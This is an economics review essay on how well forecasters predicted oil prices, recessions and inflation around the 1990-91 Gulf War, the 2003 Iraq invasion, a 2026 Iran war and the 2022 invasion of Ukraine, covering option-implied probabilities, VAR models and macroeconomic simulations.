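In September 1990 analysts at banks and consultancies forecast oil prices for each way the crisis might end. Oil & Gas Journal's *Analysts' Crisis Scenarios Gauge Oil Price Directions* (1990) collected about a dozen of these forecasts. Most put oil near $20 a barrel if Iraq withdrew peacefully, $30 to $40 after a limited military conflict, and $50 to $80 in an all-out war.

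| Analyst | If Iraq withdrew | If war broke out |
|---|---|---|
| Trimble, Shearson Lehman | $24 | $47 |
| DRI/McGraw-Hill | $24, then under $20 by mid-1991 | $45 to $48 over the winter, $20 by the third quarter of 1991 |
| Spears & Associates | $21 on average in 1991 | $40 through 1992 |
| Maxwell, C. J. Lawrence | No figure | Above $40 for several weeks, then near $20 if the coalition won and the oilfields survived |

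War broke out, and WTI averaged about $21.50 in 1991. The forecasts that assumed a peaceful withdrawal came closer to that price than most of those that assumed war.

Simon Trimble of the broker Shearson Lehman was one of the few who assigned probabilities to his scenarios. He gave a 10 per cent chance to an Iraqi withdrawal, 40 per cent to a lasting blockade with oil at $27, 20 per cent to a blockade in which Saudi Arabia did not raise output, with oil at $30, and 30 per cent to war, with oil at $47. The weighted average is $33.30. His $27 blockade price was accurate, as WTI averaged about $27 in December and early January. However, his war scenario assumed that Iraq would strike the Saudi fields, and none of the four allowed for a war that did not disrupt Saudi production, which is what happened. DRI's war case went further and assumed the loss of all Saudi output.

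Charles Maxwell distinguished between the start of a war and its result, and he came closest on both the course of prices and their final level. He still expected oil to stay above $40 for several weeks, but it touched $40 for only a few hours.

The EIA avoided forecasting a price. Its September outlook worked through constant oil prices of $20, $25 and $30 a barrel without calling any of them more likely than the others, so it cannot be scored as a price forecast. Within a month WTI was above all three. The outlook was of some use for estimating American demand, which the EIA put at 16.7 million barrels a day in 1991 if oil stayed at $25, down from 17.4 million in its previous outlook.

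### The fall of 17 January

The American-led coalition began bombing Iraq on the evening of 16 January 1991, Washington time. On the first reports, WTI for immediate delivery jumped by $6 or $7 to as much as $40 a barrel, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Oil Prices Log Record Plunge Despite War Start* (1991). Prices fell after news that the air strikes had met little resistance. WTI futures, contracts for later delivery, had closed at $32 in New York before the bombing and closed at $21.44 the next day. The $10.56 drop, about a third, was the largest in one day up to that time. The Los Angeles Times' *War Bumps Oil Prices Below $20* reported that "virtually everybody had predicted" that oil would soar once the shooting started. By late February, oil cost less than $18.

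The conditions for a fall in oil prices had built up over the winter. Industrial countries held 3.4 billion barrels of crude at the start of 1991, the most since 1982, and exporters had another 50 to 60 million barrels that they could not sell, according to IEA figures in Oil & Gas Journal's *OGJ Newsletter*. The winter was mild and the American economy was shrinking. A week before the bombing, the journal correctly concluded that only deep OPEC cuts could prevent a price collapse if the crisis ended without further loss of supply.

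The cause of the fall is less certain, because two pieces of news came within hours of each other. Iraq's air force turned out to be weak, and the IEA announced a plan to make 2.5 million barrels a day available, mostly from stocks. The United States was to supply 1.125 million of that from its Strategic Petroleum Reserve. A Cato Institute commentary written before the 2003 war credits the reserve sale, not the bombing. That is possible, since an extra 2.5 million barrels a day was about 3.8 per cent of world demand and, with elasticities adding up to 0.16, would lower the price by about 24 per cent.

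But the price kept moving with the threat to supply after the reserve sale was public. Oil rose by about $1 on 18 January after Iraqi missiles hit Israel, and Brent rose $2.90 after another missile attack on 22 January and reports of fires in Kuwait's oilfields. On the night the air war began, the price had also started to fall on the first military reports, before the IEA's announcement sped up the fall. Oil fell in 2003 too, although Washington sold nothing from its reserve then.

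### Reading probabilities out of option prices

On the eve of the bombing, a futures price of $32 could have meant that traders expected oil to cost about $32, or that they expected either $21 or $60 and did not know which. Option prices can distinguish between these cases.

A call option gives its holder the right to buy at a fixed price, called the strike. Suppose a call on oil with a strike of $40 costs 50 cents and one with a strike of $41 costs 40 cents. A trader who buys the first and sells the second pays 10 cents, and receives $1 if oil ends above $41 and nothing if it ends below $40. Ignoring interest, this implies a chance of about 10 per cent that oil ends above roughly $40. The same calculation with strikes of $41 and $42 gives the chance that oil ends above about $41, and subtracting the second chance from the first gives the chance that it ends between those two prices. Repeating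 this across all the strikes produces a probability distribution.

The general rule is compact. If *C*(*K*) is the price of a call with strike *K*, and *g*(*f*) is the probability density of the final oil price *f*, then

*C*(*K*) = discount factor × ∫ (*f* − *K*) *g*(*f*) d*f*, taken over all prices *f* above *K*

Differentiating twice with respect to *K* leaves *g*(*K*) times the discount factor, so the curvature of option prices across strikes gives the density directly.

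The exact formula fails for options on American crude because they can be exercised early, and it is also hard to apply because the exchange lists only a limited set of strikes. Melick and Thomas (1997), in *Recovering an Asset's Implied PDF from Option Prices*, handled early exercise by deriving an upper and a lower bound on each option's price for any given distribution. The bounds are close together because one month's interest at 1990 rates was only about 0.6 per cent. They then looked for the distribution that best matched the observed prices on each trading day from July 1990 to March 1991.

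Melick and Thomas also had to choose a shape for the probability distribution of prices. The standard option model, which the economist Fischer Black adapted to futures, assumes a single lognormal curve, a lopsided bell with a long tail towards high prices. In the working-paper version of *Using Options Prices to Infer PDF's for Asset Prices*, they noted that market commentary during the crisis repeatedly raised three outcomes: a return to conditions before the invasion; a severe disruption of Gulf supplies, perhaps through damage to Saudi facilities; and continued uncertainty. They therefore fitted a mixture of three lognormal curves, each with its own centre, width and weight.

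The options implied that traders saw a significant chance of a major disruption. Compared with the mixture, the standard model overstated that chance and understated how far the price would rise if the disruption came. Suppose, for example, that traders see a 90 per cent chance of oil at $22 and a 10 per cent chance of $60. A single lognormal curve with the same average and spread implies an 18 per cent chance of a price above $35, and an average price of only $45 when that happens. The single curve also assigns probability to prices between the two outcomes, so it turns a small chance of a disaster into a larger chance of something milder. An official who used it to decide how much oil to hold in reserve would plan for a milder disruption than the one traders feared.

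Such figures have limits as forecasts. Option prices include what buyers will pay for insurance, so they can overstate the chance of a disaster. Melick and Thomas cite evidence that oil futures prices were not biased in this way, which suggests that the distortion was small. Their result also depends on the choice of three curves, especially beyond the highest strike price, where no option prices exist. A single crisis has only one outcome, which can't show whether the probabilities were right. But options cover a period that other methods handle badly. Phillips and Weiner, whose study is the subject of Oil & Gas Journal's *Crude Oil Options Market Found to Be Efficient*, recommended options and futures for forecasts one to six months ahead, when expectations move prices more than supply and demand do.

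The same reasoning roughly explains the January collapse. If oil was worth $21.44 without a disruption and would have cost $60 with one, a price of $32 implied a 27 per cent chance of disruption. That chance falls from 37 to 18 per cent as the assumed war price rises from $50 to $80, the analysts' range. These figures are on the high side because they attribute the whole fall to the end of the threat and none of it to the reserve sale.

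### The recession of 1990

The American economy peaked in July 1990, the month before the invasion, and shrank until March 1991. The best-documented failure to predict this recession was by James Stock and Mark Watson, who had been publishing a monthly recession probability since May 1989. *A Procedure for Predicting Recessions with Leading Indicators* (Stock and Watson, 1993) examined what went wrong.

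Their model combined seven leading indicators, including building permits and the gaps between various interest rates. Using data up to June 1990, it put the chance of recession at 5 per cent for each month from August to the following February. The economy was in recession in all of those months, so the Brier score is 0.90, close to the worst possible. The error in the June forecast is excusable because the model could not reasonably be expected to predict an invasion, but the error in the August forecast is less so. That forecast was for the model's index of activity to grow at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent over the next six months, and the index fell at a rate of 7.3 per cent. The model did not put a high probability on the economy already being in recession until it had the data for November, when it gave 80 per cent. Even then, it put the chance of recession three months later at just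 23 per cent.

Stock and Watson found that almost all of the 45 indicators they checked had done badly at predicting the 1990 recession. Interest-rate gaps failed because tight money had pushed short-term rates above long-term ones before the recessions that began in 1973, 1980 and 1981, but in July 1990 the ten-year rate was still 0.38 percentage points above the one-year rate. A few series did give a warning, including building permits, consumer expectations, share prices and the price of oil. Stock and Watson found it hard to see how anyone could have chosen these beforehand.

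Other models did no better. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis used a Bayesian vector autoregression, which predicts each economic series from recent values of all the series in the model, within limits that the modeller sets in advance. Runkle (1990), in *Bad News From a Forecasting Model of the U.S. Economy*, found that it had been too optimistic about growth in 1990, especially in consumption and housing. By 30 November 1990 it was predicting a likely recession in 1991, but the recession had already begun four months earlier. Runkle saw no reason in the errors to think the model unsound. That is fair if a war caused them, but it leaves open how useful the model is during a war.

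Fintzen and Stekler (1999), in *Why did forecasters fail to predict the 1990 recession?*, compared private and official forecasts with the data available at the time. They concluded that data problems might have contributed to the errors, but that individual forecasters might still have been able to predict the recession. They also considered whether forecasters had reasons to publish something other than their best guess. An economist who alone predicts a recession that does not come is penalized more than one who misses a real one along with everyone else.

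Estimates of how much oil contributed to the 1990–91 recession differ. Stock and Watson's later paper, *How Did Leading Indicator Forecasts Perform During the 2001 Recession?*, attributes the recession mainly to a sharp fall in consumption, as households reacted to the uncertainty after the invasion of Kuwait and to the jump in oil prices. The economy peaked before the invasion, which is evidence against the war being the only cause, but the steep decline began in October, when oil prices were highest.

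Kilian and Vigfusson (2016), in *The Role of Oil Price Shocks in Causing U.S. Recessions*, compared two kinds of model on American data since 1974. In a linear model, a given percentage rise in the oil price always has the same effect, and oil shocks account for a cumulative loss of at most about 1 per cent of GDP in the episodes they studied. James Hamilton's model adds an extra effect when oil rises above its highest price of the previous three years, which makes the estimated losses several times larger in some episodes. Their tests find evidence against the linear model only in the autumn of 1990, and that evidence is weak. The linear model fits better on average across all the major price rises. They also find that five of the eight price rises above the three-year high led to a recession. For 1990, the evidence therefore better supports a small direct effect of oil, though fear may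 have had a larger effect on spending, which neither model measures separately.

The analysts of September 1990 had disagreed about the economic consequences as well as the price. Stanford Field of SRI International warned that an all-out war would turn a recession into a major depression. Trimble expected much less damage than in the 1970s, because oil now made up a smaller share of national income. The recession lasted eight months, which was closer to Trimble's forecast than to Field's.

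### Forecasting the 2003 war

Forecasters had far more warning of the second war with Iraq. The American government argued for it in public for months, which gave economists time to estimate its costs. In *The Economic Consequences of a War in Iraq* (2002), William Nordhaus of Yale University estimated that the war would cost the United States between $100 billion and $1.9 trillion over ten years, depending on whether it was a quick victory or a protracted conflict. In the quick scenario, oil became slightly cheaper. In the protracted scenario, a large and lasting loss of Gulf oil made it much more expensive, and oil and its effects on the economy made up more than half of the total cost. In a version for *The New York Review of Books*, Nordhaus called his estimates "virtually certain to be wrong in some respects".

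Most official figures were lower. In January 2003, The Christian Science Monitor's *How war would hit US wallets* reported congressional estimates of about $50 billion for a month of fighting and several months of clearing up. Lawrence Lindsey, a former economic adviser to President Bush, had suggested $100 billion to $200 billion, and the White House distanced itself from that figure.

By 2014 Congress had provided roughly $800 billion for the war in Iraq, not counting later costs such as the care of veterans. That is eight times Nordhaus's lower total and about sixteen times the Congressional estimate. The official forecasts underestimated how long the war would last. Nordhaus's protracted scenario combined a long war with a large loss of oil. The occupation did last for years, but the other Gulf states kept exporting, and Iraq was producing around 2 million barrels a day again by 2004,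 so neither of his scenarios matched what happened.

In *What Do Financial Markets Think of War in Iraq?* (2003), Andrew Leigh, Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz used market prices to estimate the effects of war. An early prediction market, an online exchange based in Ireland, traded a contract that paid $10 if Saddam Hussein had lost power by 30 June 2003 (Al Bawaba, *Stanford study*). A price of $7 implied a 70 per cent chance that he would be gone by then. Leigh, Wolfers and Zitzewitz ran several tests and judged the contract's price a plausible measure of the probability of war.

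Their method was to compare movements in the contract with movements in other prices:

change in oil price = *a* + *b* × change in the probability of war

If the contract goes from $7 to $8, the probability has risen by 10 percentage points. They found that oil tended to rise by about $1 a barrel on such occasions, which implies that a move from no chance of war to certainty would raise the price by about $10. From futures prices, they inferred that the increase would disappear within about a year and a half.

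Leigh and colleagues also used options to study the war's effect on shares. They estimated a 70 per cent probability that war would lower the American market by up to 15 per cent, a 20 per cent probability of a fall of 15 to 30 per cent, and a 10 per cent probability of a larger fall. The average fall is about 13 per cent, using the middle of each of the first two ranges and assuming 35 per cent for the worst. In a press release quoted by The Harvard Crimson, Wolfers said that by the middle of March investors had already built about 95 per cent of the effect into American share prices, a loss of $1.1 trillion.

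The method's assumptions can fail. Saddam might have gone into exile or lost power in a coup, in which case the contract would have paid out without a war. News that raised the odds of war might have moved oil prices for other reasons. The contract also did not distinguish between kinds of war, so the $10 is an average over wars that might have gone well or badly.

The invasion began on 20 March. WTI fell from nearly $38 on 12 March to about $27 at the close on 21 March. The entire estimated war effect disappeared in nine days, whereas futures had implied that this would take eighteen months. The S&P 500 index of American shares rose by about 12 per cent between 11 and 21 March. If shares had been 13 per cent below their peacetime value, a full recovery would have required a 15 per cent rise, so the rebound fits the estimate quite well, provided no other news affected prices. Leigh and colleagues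 had measured investors' fears reasonably accurately, and the war's effect on markets was at the mild end of what investors had feared.

The forecast of the oil price a year and a half ahead was too low. Oil passed $50 a barrel in the autumn of 2004, mainly because demand was growing quickly, and the contract on Saddam could not have captured that growth.

### Whether prices fall once a war begins

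Oil prices spiked before the fighting began in January 1991 and March 2003, then fell once it started. Commentators often generalize from these two cases, but the pattern fits very few others. If a fall were as likely as a rise, two falls in a row would happen by chance one time in four. The two cases also aren't independent, since traders in 2003 could remember 1991.

The same crisis contains a counter-example, because Iraq's invasion of Kuwait itself started a war and the price of oil nearly doubled afterwards. Prices also rose after the fighting began in October 1973 and in 2026. *A Data-Driven Guide for Navigating the 2026 Oil Price Shock* (Niculescu and Rahl, 2026) reports that WTI rose from about $70 to nearly $100 in the three weeks after the first strikes on Iran.

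Both price falls happened under conditions that the other wars lacked. The attacking side had spent months assembling its forces in public, so the price already included a large risk premium. Other producers could cover Iraq's exports, which in 1991 had been off the market for five months. Within days, traders learned that Iraq could not damage Saudi oilfields or close the Strait of Hormuz. By contrast, the wars of October 1973 and August 1990 surprised most traders, so the price had little risk premium to lose, and in 2026 the strait closed.

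Oil may still fall more often than it rises when a war starts, because the price beforehand already includes the risk of a large rise. With a 27 per cent chance of $60 and a 73 per cent chance of about $21, oil costs $32 on the eve of war. It then falls by $11 in nearly three cases out of four and rises by $28 in the rest. Someone who sold oil at the start of every such war would usually make money but would break even on average.

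## The forecasting models in use before 2022

In 1990 most analysts used judgement to estimate prices in their scenarios. Over the next thirty years, central banks and research institutes came to rely more on formal models. Some of these models explain past changes in the oil price or forecast future ones. Others calculate how a commodity shock affects growth and inflation.

### Separating supply, demand and fear

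Oil prices can rise because production falls, because the world economy is booming, or because buyers fear a future shortage. *Not All Oil Price Shocks Are Alike* (Kilian, 2009) separated these causes with a structural VAR of three monthly series from 1973 to 2007. The series are the change in world crude production, the inflation-adjusted price that American refiners paid for imported oil, and an index of world economic activity built from freight rates for dry cargoes such as grain, coal and iron ore. When trade is slack, idle ships can take extra cargo at little extra cost, but once every ship is in use, more demand pushes freight rates up steeply, so high rates indicate a boom.

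The estimation has two steps. Kilian first predicted each series from the previous 24 months of all three. The gap between the prediction and the actual figure is that month's surprise. He then divided the surprises among three kinds of shock:

production surprise = *a* × supply shock

activity surprise = *b* × supply shock + *c* × aggregate demand shock

price surprise = *d* × supply shock + *e* × aggregate demand shock + *f* × oil-specific demand shock

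The first two lines leave out some terms because the model makes two assumptions. The first is that producers do not react to a change in demand within the same month, because changing output is costly and they are unsure how long the change in demand will last. The second is that a rise in the oil price that starts in the oil market takes at least a month to slow the world economy. Without these assumptions, forecasters could not use the data to separate the shocks.

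Suppose that in one month production is 2 per cent below the model's prediction, activity is as predicted, and the oil price is 10 per cent higher than predicted. If each 1 per cent of unexpectedly lost production usually raises the price by half a per cent at once and leaves activity unchanged, the supply shock explains 1 point of the price rise and aggregate demand explains none. The model attributes the other 9 points to oil-specific demand. Kilian interprets this remainder as precautionary demand, meaning buying by people who fear a shortage. He notes that it jumps at events such as the outbreak of the Gulf War, and that its effect on the price has a correlation of up to 80 per cent with a separate measure of fear taken from futures prices. However, the remainder would also include the effects of anything else the model leaves out.

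In Kilian's estimates, a typical supply disruption raises the oil price only slightly, for about eight months, partly because producers elsewhere pump more. An increase in aggregate demand raises it a lot, with much of the effect delayed by half a year. Precautionary demand raises the price immediately, and the effect lasts. Kilian attributes the 1990–91 spike almost entirely to precautionary demand, which the elasticity rule also suggests. After the Iranian revolution, extra production elsewhere more than made up for Iran's cutbacks, and the price rose because fear of shortages in 1979 added to demand that was already high from a world boom. The estimates do not cover the 1973 embargo because the regressions need two years of earlier data, so the estimated shocks begin in 1975.

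Ryan and Michieka (2024), in *Not All Oil Price Shocks Are Alike. A Replication of Kilian*, extended the data to January 2025 and reached the same conclusions. They also kept the same assumptions, including the controversial one that oil supply is fixed in the short run. In the monthly data of Caldara and colleagues, assuming fixed supply implies a demand elasticity near 1, so losing 5 per cent of supply raises the price by only about 5 per cent. The small estimated effect of supply disruptions therefore follows partly from this assumption. An earlier version of the same elasticity study, Caldara, Iacoviello and Cavallo (2016), found that supply shocks and oil-specific demand together cause most oil price movements.

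The 2026 war provides a rough check on the elasticity. If the elasticity were 1, the oil price would have risen by about 14 per cent, the same as the share of supply lost, but it rose by more than three times as much. In Kilian's framework, fear of future shortages would account for the difference. That may be partly right, but Gulf oil was missing from the market for months, and a lower elasticity is a simpler explanation for the rise.

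The model is much better at explaining past prices than at forecasting a war. Its shocks are by definition what past data failed to predict, so it cannot predict when the next one will come. Ryan and Michieka note in a footnote that a backward-looking structural VAR will not predict abrupt change well. The model can produce conditional forecasts, though. In *Forecasting the Price of Oil*, Alquist, Kilian and Vigfusson (2011) used the fear shocks of January 1979 to February 1980, taken from a later version of the model, as future shocks to estimate how the price would respond to a similar scare. The result depends on the next scare resembling that one, and on the model being linear, so that a shock twice as large has exactly twice the effect. Kilian saw little hope of estimating how news turns into fear, because the relationship is so far from linear.

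The decomposition also matters for the fourth link. Oil prices rose steeply from 2003 without causing a major American recession in the years Kilian studied. He attributes this to a booming world economy, which was driving the price up. A forecaster who applied the average effect of past oil price rises would have predicted a downturn.

### Futures prices and models against the no-change forecast

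Many central banks and the IMF have used the price of oil futures as their forecast of the oil price. Alquist and colleagues tested this practice on American crude from 1991 to 2009. The table gives each forecast's squared error as a ratio to that of the no-change forecast. It also includes two VARs from the same paper, which forecast the inflation-adjusted price of imported oil from December 1991 to August 2009. One uses 12 months of past data on production, activity, the oil price and oil inventories. The other uses Kilian's three series with 24 months of past data, as he did.

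| Months ahead | Futures price | VAR, four series, 12 months of data | VAR, Kilian's three series, 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.15 |
| 6 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 1.27 |
| 9 | 0.98 | 1.05 | 1.44 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.41 |

None of the gains from using futures prices instead of a no-change forecast is statistically significant. The typical no-change error was $4.50 a barrel at one month, $9.80 at three months and $17.40 at a year. The largest gain was at a year, where using futures would have cut the error by only $0.50, to $16.90. At one and three months, futures prices correctly predicted whether the price would rise or fall less than half the time. At horizons of two to seven years, their squared errors were 16 to 28 per cent larger than those of the no-change forecast.

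The results of these comparisons depend on the sample period. Using data through February 2007, Alquist and Kilian (2010) found that the no-change forecast tended to be more accurate than the alternatives at every horizon up to a year.

Futures have forecast oil prices poorly partly because their price contains more than a forecast. Alquist and Kilian (2008), in *What Do We Learn from the Price of Crude Oil Futures?*, attribute the errors to variation in the gap between futures and current prices. They explain this variation by the convenience yield, the value to a refiner of having oil in the tank. When buyers fear a shortage, they pay extra for oil now, so the futures price falls below the current price even if nobody expects oil to become that much cheaper. A central bank that treats this gap as a forecast will predict a fall in prices when buyers most fear a shortage.

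The VARs did better at short horizons, but the version with the structure Kilian used to explain history forecast less accurately than the other. Each of its equations has 73 coefficients, enough to fit accidents of the past along with lasting patterns. The better VAR's accuracy also depended on which oil price it was forecasting. Its one-month ratio was 0.90 for American crude, instead of 0.81. A much simpler method did about as well at three months. Alquist and colleagues assumed that oil would rise or fall by the same percentage as an index of other industrial raw materials had over the previous three months, and this cut the squared error by 22 per cent. Raw material prices respond to world demand, so they probably reflect booms and slumps before oil prices do. The method's advantage had disappeared at a horizon of one year.

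Averaging several methods is more reliable than choosing one. *Forecasting the Real Price of Oil in a Changing World* reports that, over a twenty-year period, such combinations would have beaten the no-change forecast at every horizon up to two years. They would have reduced the squared error by up to 18 per cent, or the typical error by about 9 per cent, and predicted the direction of price changes correctly up to 77 per cent of the time. Garratt, Vahey and Zhang (2018) extended the test to Brent and to the end of 2017 and found similar results.

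Almost none of this evidence comes from wartime. The VAR test starts ten months after the Gulf War ended, and the only major Gulf war it covers is the invasion of Iraq, when the price spike was brief. A model can reach a ratio of 0.8 by tracking ordinary business cycles and still be no help in forecasting prices when a strait closes.

### Forecasting the range of prices

A single price forecast doesn't show how uncertain it is, so Bjørnland, Hardy and Korobilis (2026), in *Forecasting Oil Prices Across the Distribution*, forecast three points in the range of possible prices: the median, the 10th percentile, which the price has a 10 per cent chance of falling below, and the 90th percentile, which it has a 10 per cent chance of exceeding. Their quantile VAR has a separate set of coefficients for each point, where an ordinary VAR has only one set. Financial stress, for example, can therefore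 lower the 10th percentile a lot while barely moving the median.

Each version of the model contains the real oil price, world consumption of liquid fuels and one of twelve other indicators. The data run from January 1975 to February 2025. Bjørnland and colleagues re-estimated the model every month using the data up to that point and forecast one to twelve months ahead, mainly for the years since 2008.

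They judged the results with the quantile score, which penalises errors unevenly. Suppose the forecast of the 90th percentile is $100. If oil reaches $120, the penalty is 0.9 × 20, or 18. If it ends at $80, the penalty is 0.1 × 20, or 2. A forecast that sets the upper end of the range too low therefore gets a large penalty when prices spike.

The model improves most on a no-change forecast at the lower end of the distribution. With an index of macroeconomic uncertainty as the extra indicator, its scores were 11 to 24 per cent better for the 10th percentile. For the median, they were 6 to 9 per cent better in the first two months and barely better after that. These gains may be overstated because the benchmark uses monthly average prices, and Bjørnland and colleagues acknowledge that the last daily price of the month would make a stronger one. The same problem affects the older VAR tests.

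At the 90th percentile, forecasts using the same indicator were worse than a no-change forecast at every horizon. A rival VAR in which the size of typical surprises varies over time beat the quantile VAR at the upper end in every comparison in the main tables. Averaging the two models, with 40 per cent of the weight on the quantile VAR and an index of financial uncertainty as the indicator, improved on the rival by 9 per cent at the lower end and 3 per cent at the upper end. Bjørnland and colleagues' explanation for the asymmetry is that price collapses tend to follow visible financial stress, while spikes often come from supply disruptions that earlier data do not reveal. A war in an oil region threatens a spike, so war forecasters most need the upper half of the distribution.

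The results for individual crises are mixed. In 1990–91 the quantile VAR's upper-end forecasts were 5 to 15 per cent better than a no-change forecast at one month and no better on average at three months. At one year they were 12 to 38 per cent better, but an ordinary Bayesian VAR was about 50 per cent better. In the surge of 2021–22 the quantile VAR was 21 to 38 per cent worse than no change at one month and 14 to 28 per cent better at six. Each episode contains only a couple of years of overlapping forecasts, so these figures are weak evidence for preferring one model in the next war.

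### Measuring geopolitical risk from newspapers

Two economists at the Federal Reserve Board, Dario Caldara and Matteo Iacoviello, built the most widely used index of geopolitical risk by counting newspaper articles. Each month a program searches ten large newspapers, most of them American, for articles that combine words about war, terrorism, nuclear weapons or military tension with words about threats or attacks. The index is the share of all articles that match. It starts in 1985, and a longer version based on three American newspapers goes back to 1900. Separate indices cover threats, such as a military build-up, and acts, such as the start of a war.

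Bjørnland and colleagues included these indices among their twelve indicators. For the years since 2013, the quantile VAR with the threats index forecast the 90th percentile 14 to 16 per cent better than an ordinary Bayesian VAR at four to six months, but 24 per cent worse at one month. At the lower end of the range it was worse at every horizon, by 62 per cent at a year. The acts index improved forecasts by only 2 or 3 per cent at either end, when they combined the quantile VAR with the stronger benchmark. The threats index therefore seems to contain some information about price spikes a few months away, but the gain is against the weaker benchmark, the Bayesian VAR, and disappears at one month, the horizon at which a crisis usually hits.

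Caldara and Iacoviello found that a rise in their geopolitical risk index tends to precede lower investment and employment. Their later work with colleagues, on several dozen countries over more than a century, links higher geopolitical risk to weaker economic activity and higher inflation. Such risk could also reduce inflation, because frightened households and firms spend less, but on average higher commodity prices and disrupted trade have had the stronger effect.

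These are averages over very different events, and the index does not separate wars that threaten oil from wars that do not. The attacks of September 2001 produced one of its highest readings, but Kilian's model shows that precautionary demand for oil fell afterwards. The index also rises when newspapers report a danger, which may be too late to help a forecaster.

### From a commodity shock to growth and inflation

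Unlike the oil models, large macroeconomic models estimate how a price rise affects the wider economy. The National Institute of Economic and Social Research (NIESR) in London maintains one called NiGEM, which links equations for many countries. The user enters a higher oil, gas or food price. In models of this type, import costs rise first and then consumer prices. Households can buy less with their wages, so consumption and output fall. Wages may then catch up with prices, central banks may raise interest rates, and commodity exporters spend part of their extra income on other countries' goods.

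NIESR's *Re-evaluating the Economic Costs of the Russia-Ukraine Conflict* (2022) assumed that oil prices would rise by 30 per cent, European gas prices by 90 per cent and food prices by 17 per cent. It estimated that these increases would add about 2 percentage points to world inflation in 2022 and 1 point in 2023. A second run of the model added a worldwide rise in uncertainty, which reduced growth by a further 0.2 points. Because the price rises were assumptions, any error in them would carry through to the inflation and growth estimates.

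Pass-through is the parameter that affects inflation most directly. If the 17 per cent rise applies to food commodities, food is a quarter of household spending and 30 per cent of the rise is passed on to shop prices, consumer prices go up by about 1.3 per cent. With a pass-through of 20 per cent, they go up by about 0.9 per cent. The effect on growth depends more on how strongly central banks respond, how far wages follow prices, how quickly exporters spend their revenue, and whether households expect the shock to last.

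Trade models with many sectors usually start from a lost quantity instead of a price. The modeller takes a table of what each industry in each country buys from every other and removes some energy or grain. In these general equilibrium models, prices then adjust and buyers switch to other inputs and suppliers until supply equals demand in every market. Most of these models leave out money and central banks, so they calculate lost real income but are of little use for forecasting inflation.

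The parameter that drives their results is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can replace one input with another. A one-industry version shows why. Let *E* be energy and *X* all other inputs, both equal to 1 before the war, let *a* be energy's share of costs, and let *σ* be the elasticity. Then

output = [*a* × *E*^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*) + (1 − *a*) × *X*^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*)]^(*σ*/(*σ* − 1))

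With energy at 4 per cent of costs and other inputs unchanged, output falls as follows:

| Elasticity of substitution | Energy falls 10% | Energy falls 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 7.2% |
| 0.05 | 1.2% | 17.2% |

For a small loss, all three elasticities give an answer near 1 per cent or below, and the cost share alone gives a fair estimate, but for a large loss the answer depends mainly on the elasticity. Ordinary years contain only small losses, so they provide little evidence about which elasticity is right. The elasticity also rises with time as firms change equipment and find new suppliers, so a modeller who uses a long-run figure for the first months of a war will understate the damage. The full models include a second elasticity for how easily buyers switch between countries, which matters most for goods such as pipeline gas that few suppliers can deliver.

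### Models of rare disasters

Nearly all these methods treat fear as an external shock. In rare-disaster models, people know that a catastrophe is possible and act on its probability, which changes over time. Economists first used the idea to explain why shares earn so much more than safe bonds. Kilian, Plante and Richter applied it to oil in work on geopolitical risk, and the Dallas Fed later used their model for its 2026 scenarios.

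Kilian, Plante and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of the 2026 Iran War on U.S. Inflation*, set out how it works. In any quarter a major disruption either is or is not under way. If it is, it continues into the next quarter with a probability of 0.67, which gives an average length of three quarters, like the disruption of 1973. If it is not, one begins with probability *p*, which follows the rule

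ln *p*(now) = 0.5 × ln *p*(normal) + 0.5 × ln *p*(last quarter) + 1.4 × *ε*

where *ε* is a random shock with a standard deviation of 1. If the normal probability is 1 per cent, a shock of one standard deviation raises it to about 4 per cent. It then falls back to 2 per cent in the next quarter and 1.4 per cent in the one after.

This probability affects today's price through storage. Suppose oil will cost $70 next quarter without a disruption and $150 with one. When the chance of disruption rises from 2 to 10 per cent, the expected price rises from $71.60 to $78. Storage firms buy oil today to sell next quarter, and they keep buying until today's price is close to the expected price, less the cost of holding the oil. The actual rise is somewhat smaller, because the stored barrels would lower next quarter's price. Stored oil is not available to refineries, so output falls even though every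 well is still producing.

Inventories help distinguish price rises caused by fear of a shortage from those caused by an actual one. Kilian and colleagues explain that prices rise in both cases, but firms build up stocks when they anticipate a disruption and draw them down once it happens. A model without inventories, like Kilian's original VAR, has to rely on assumptions about timing to separate the two.

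Nobody observes *p* directly. Kilian, Plante and colleagues chose the speed at which it fades so that the model would match the oil price rise during the twelve-day war of June 2025, and the size of its shocks to help match the volatility of oil price uncertainty. One short war is little evidence for a number that determines how long fear lasts. Inferring *p* from the oil price would also be circular, because the high price would be both the evidence of traders' fear and the thing that fear is supposed to explain. Option prices and prediction markets offer a partly independent estimate. A forecaster could use them to set *p* and let the model calculate the effect on prices and output, but the model has no mechanism that would raise *p* before the news arrives.

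## The 2022 invasion of Ukraine: oil, gas and inflation

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The two countries produced about 2 per cent of world GDP but supplied about 11 per cent of the world's oil exports and 20 per cent of its gas exports, according to the OECD. Gas was already expensive before the invasion. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, date the start of the gas crisis to the summer of 2021, when Russia's state company Gazprom began holding back deliveries. The European gas price rose from under €20 a megawatt-hour at the start of 2021 to nearly €150 in December.

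### The forecasts of March to May 2022

The first official estimates assumed that the price rises of the war's opening days would last. The OECD calculated that average prices from 24 February to 9 March were above those of January by 33 per cent for oil and 85 per cent for European gas. When it ran NiGEM with these rises lasting a full year and a deep recession in Russia, world growth was more than 1 percentage point lower and world inflation about 2.5 points higher. NIESR, which maintains NiGEM, ran the model in March and again in May. Its *One Year On* (2023) reports that in March its economists expected sanctions to push oil above $140 a barrel. The World Bank (2022) forecast commodity prices in April, and the IEA estimated how much Russian oil the market would lose.

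| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, March | World growth more than 1 point lower in the first year | About 3.3% in 2022, against 4.5% expected before the war |
| NIESR, March | Oil above $140 a barrel | Brent peaked just under $140 and averaged about $100 in 2022 |
| NIESR, March | Inflation in 2022 of 5.5% in the euro area, 7% in the UK and 7.1% in the US | 8.4%, 9.1% and 8.0% |
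| NIESR, May | War adds about 2 points to world inflation in 2022 | World inflation of 8.7%, from all causes |
| World Bank, April | Brent at $100 in 2022 and $92 in 2023 | About $100 and $82 |
| World Bank, April | European gas at twice its 2021 price | About 2.5 times |
| IEA, March | Russia loses 3 million barrels a day of output from April | Nearly 1 million in April, 0.3 million by July |

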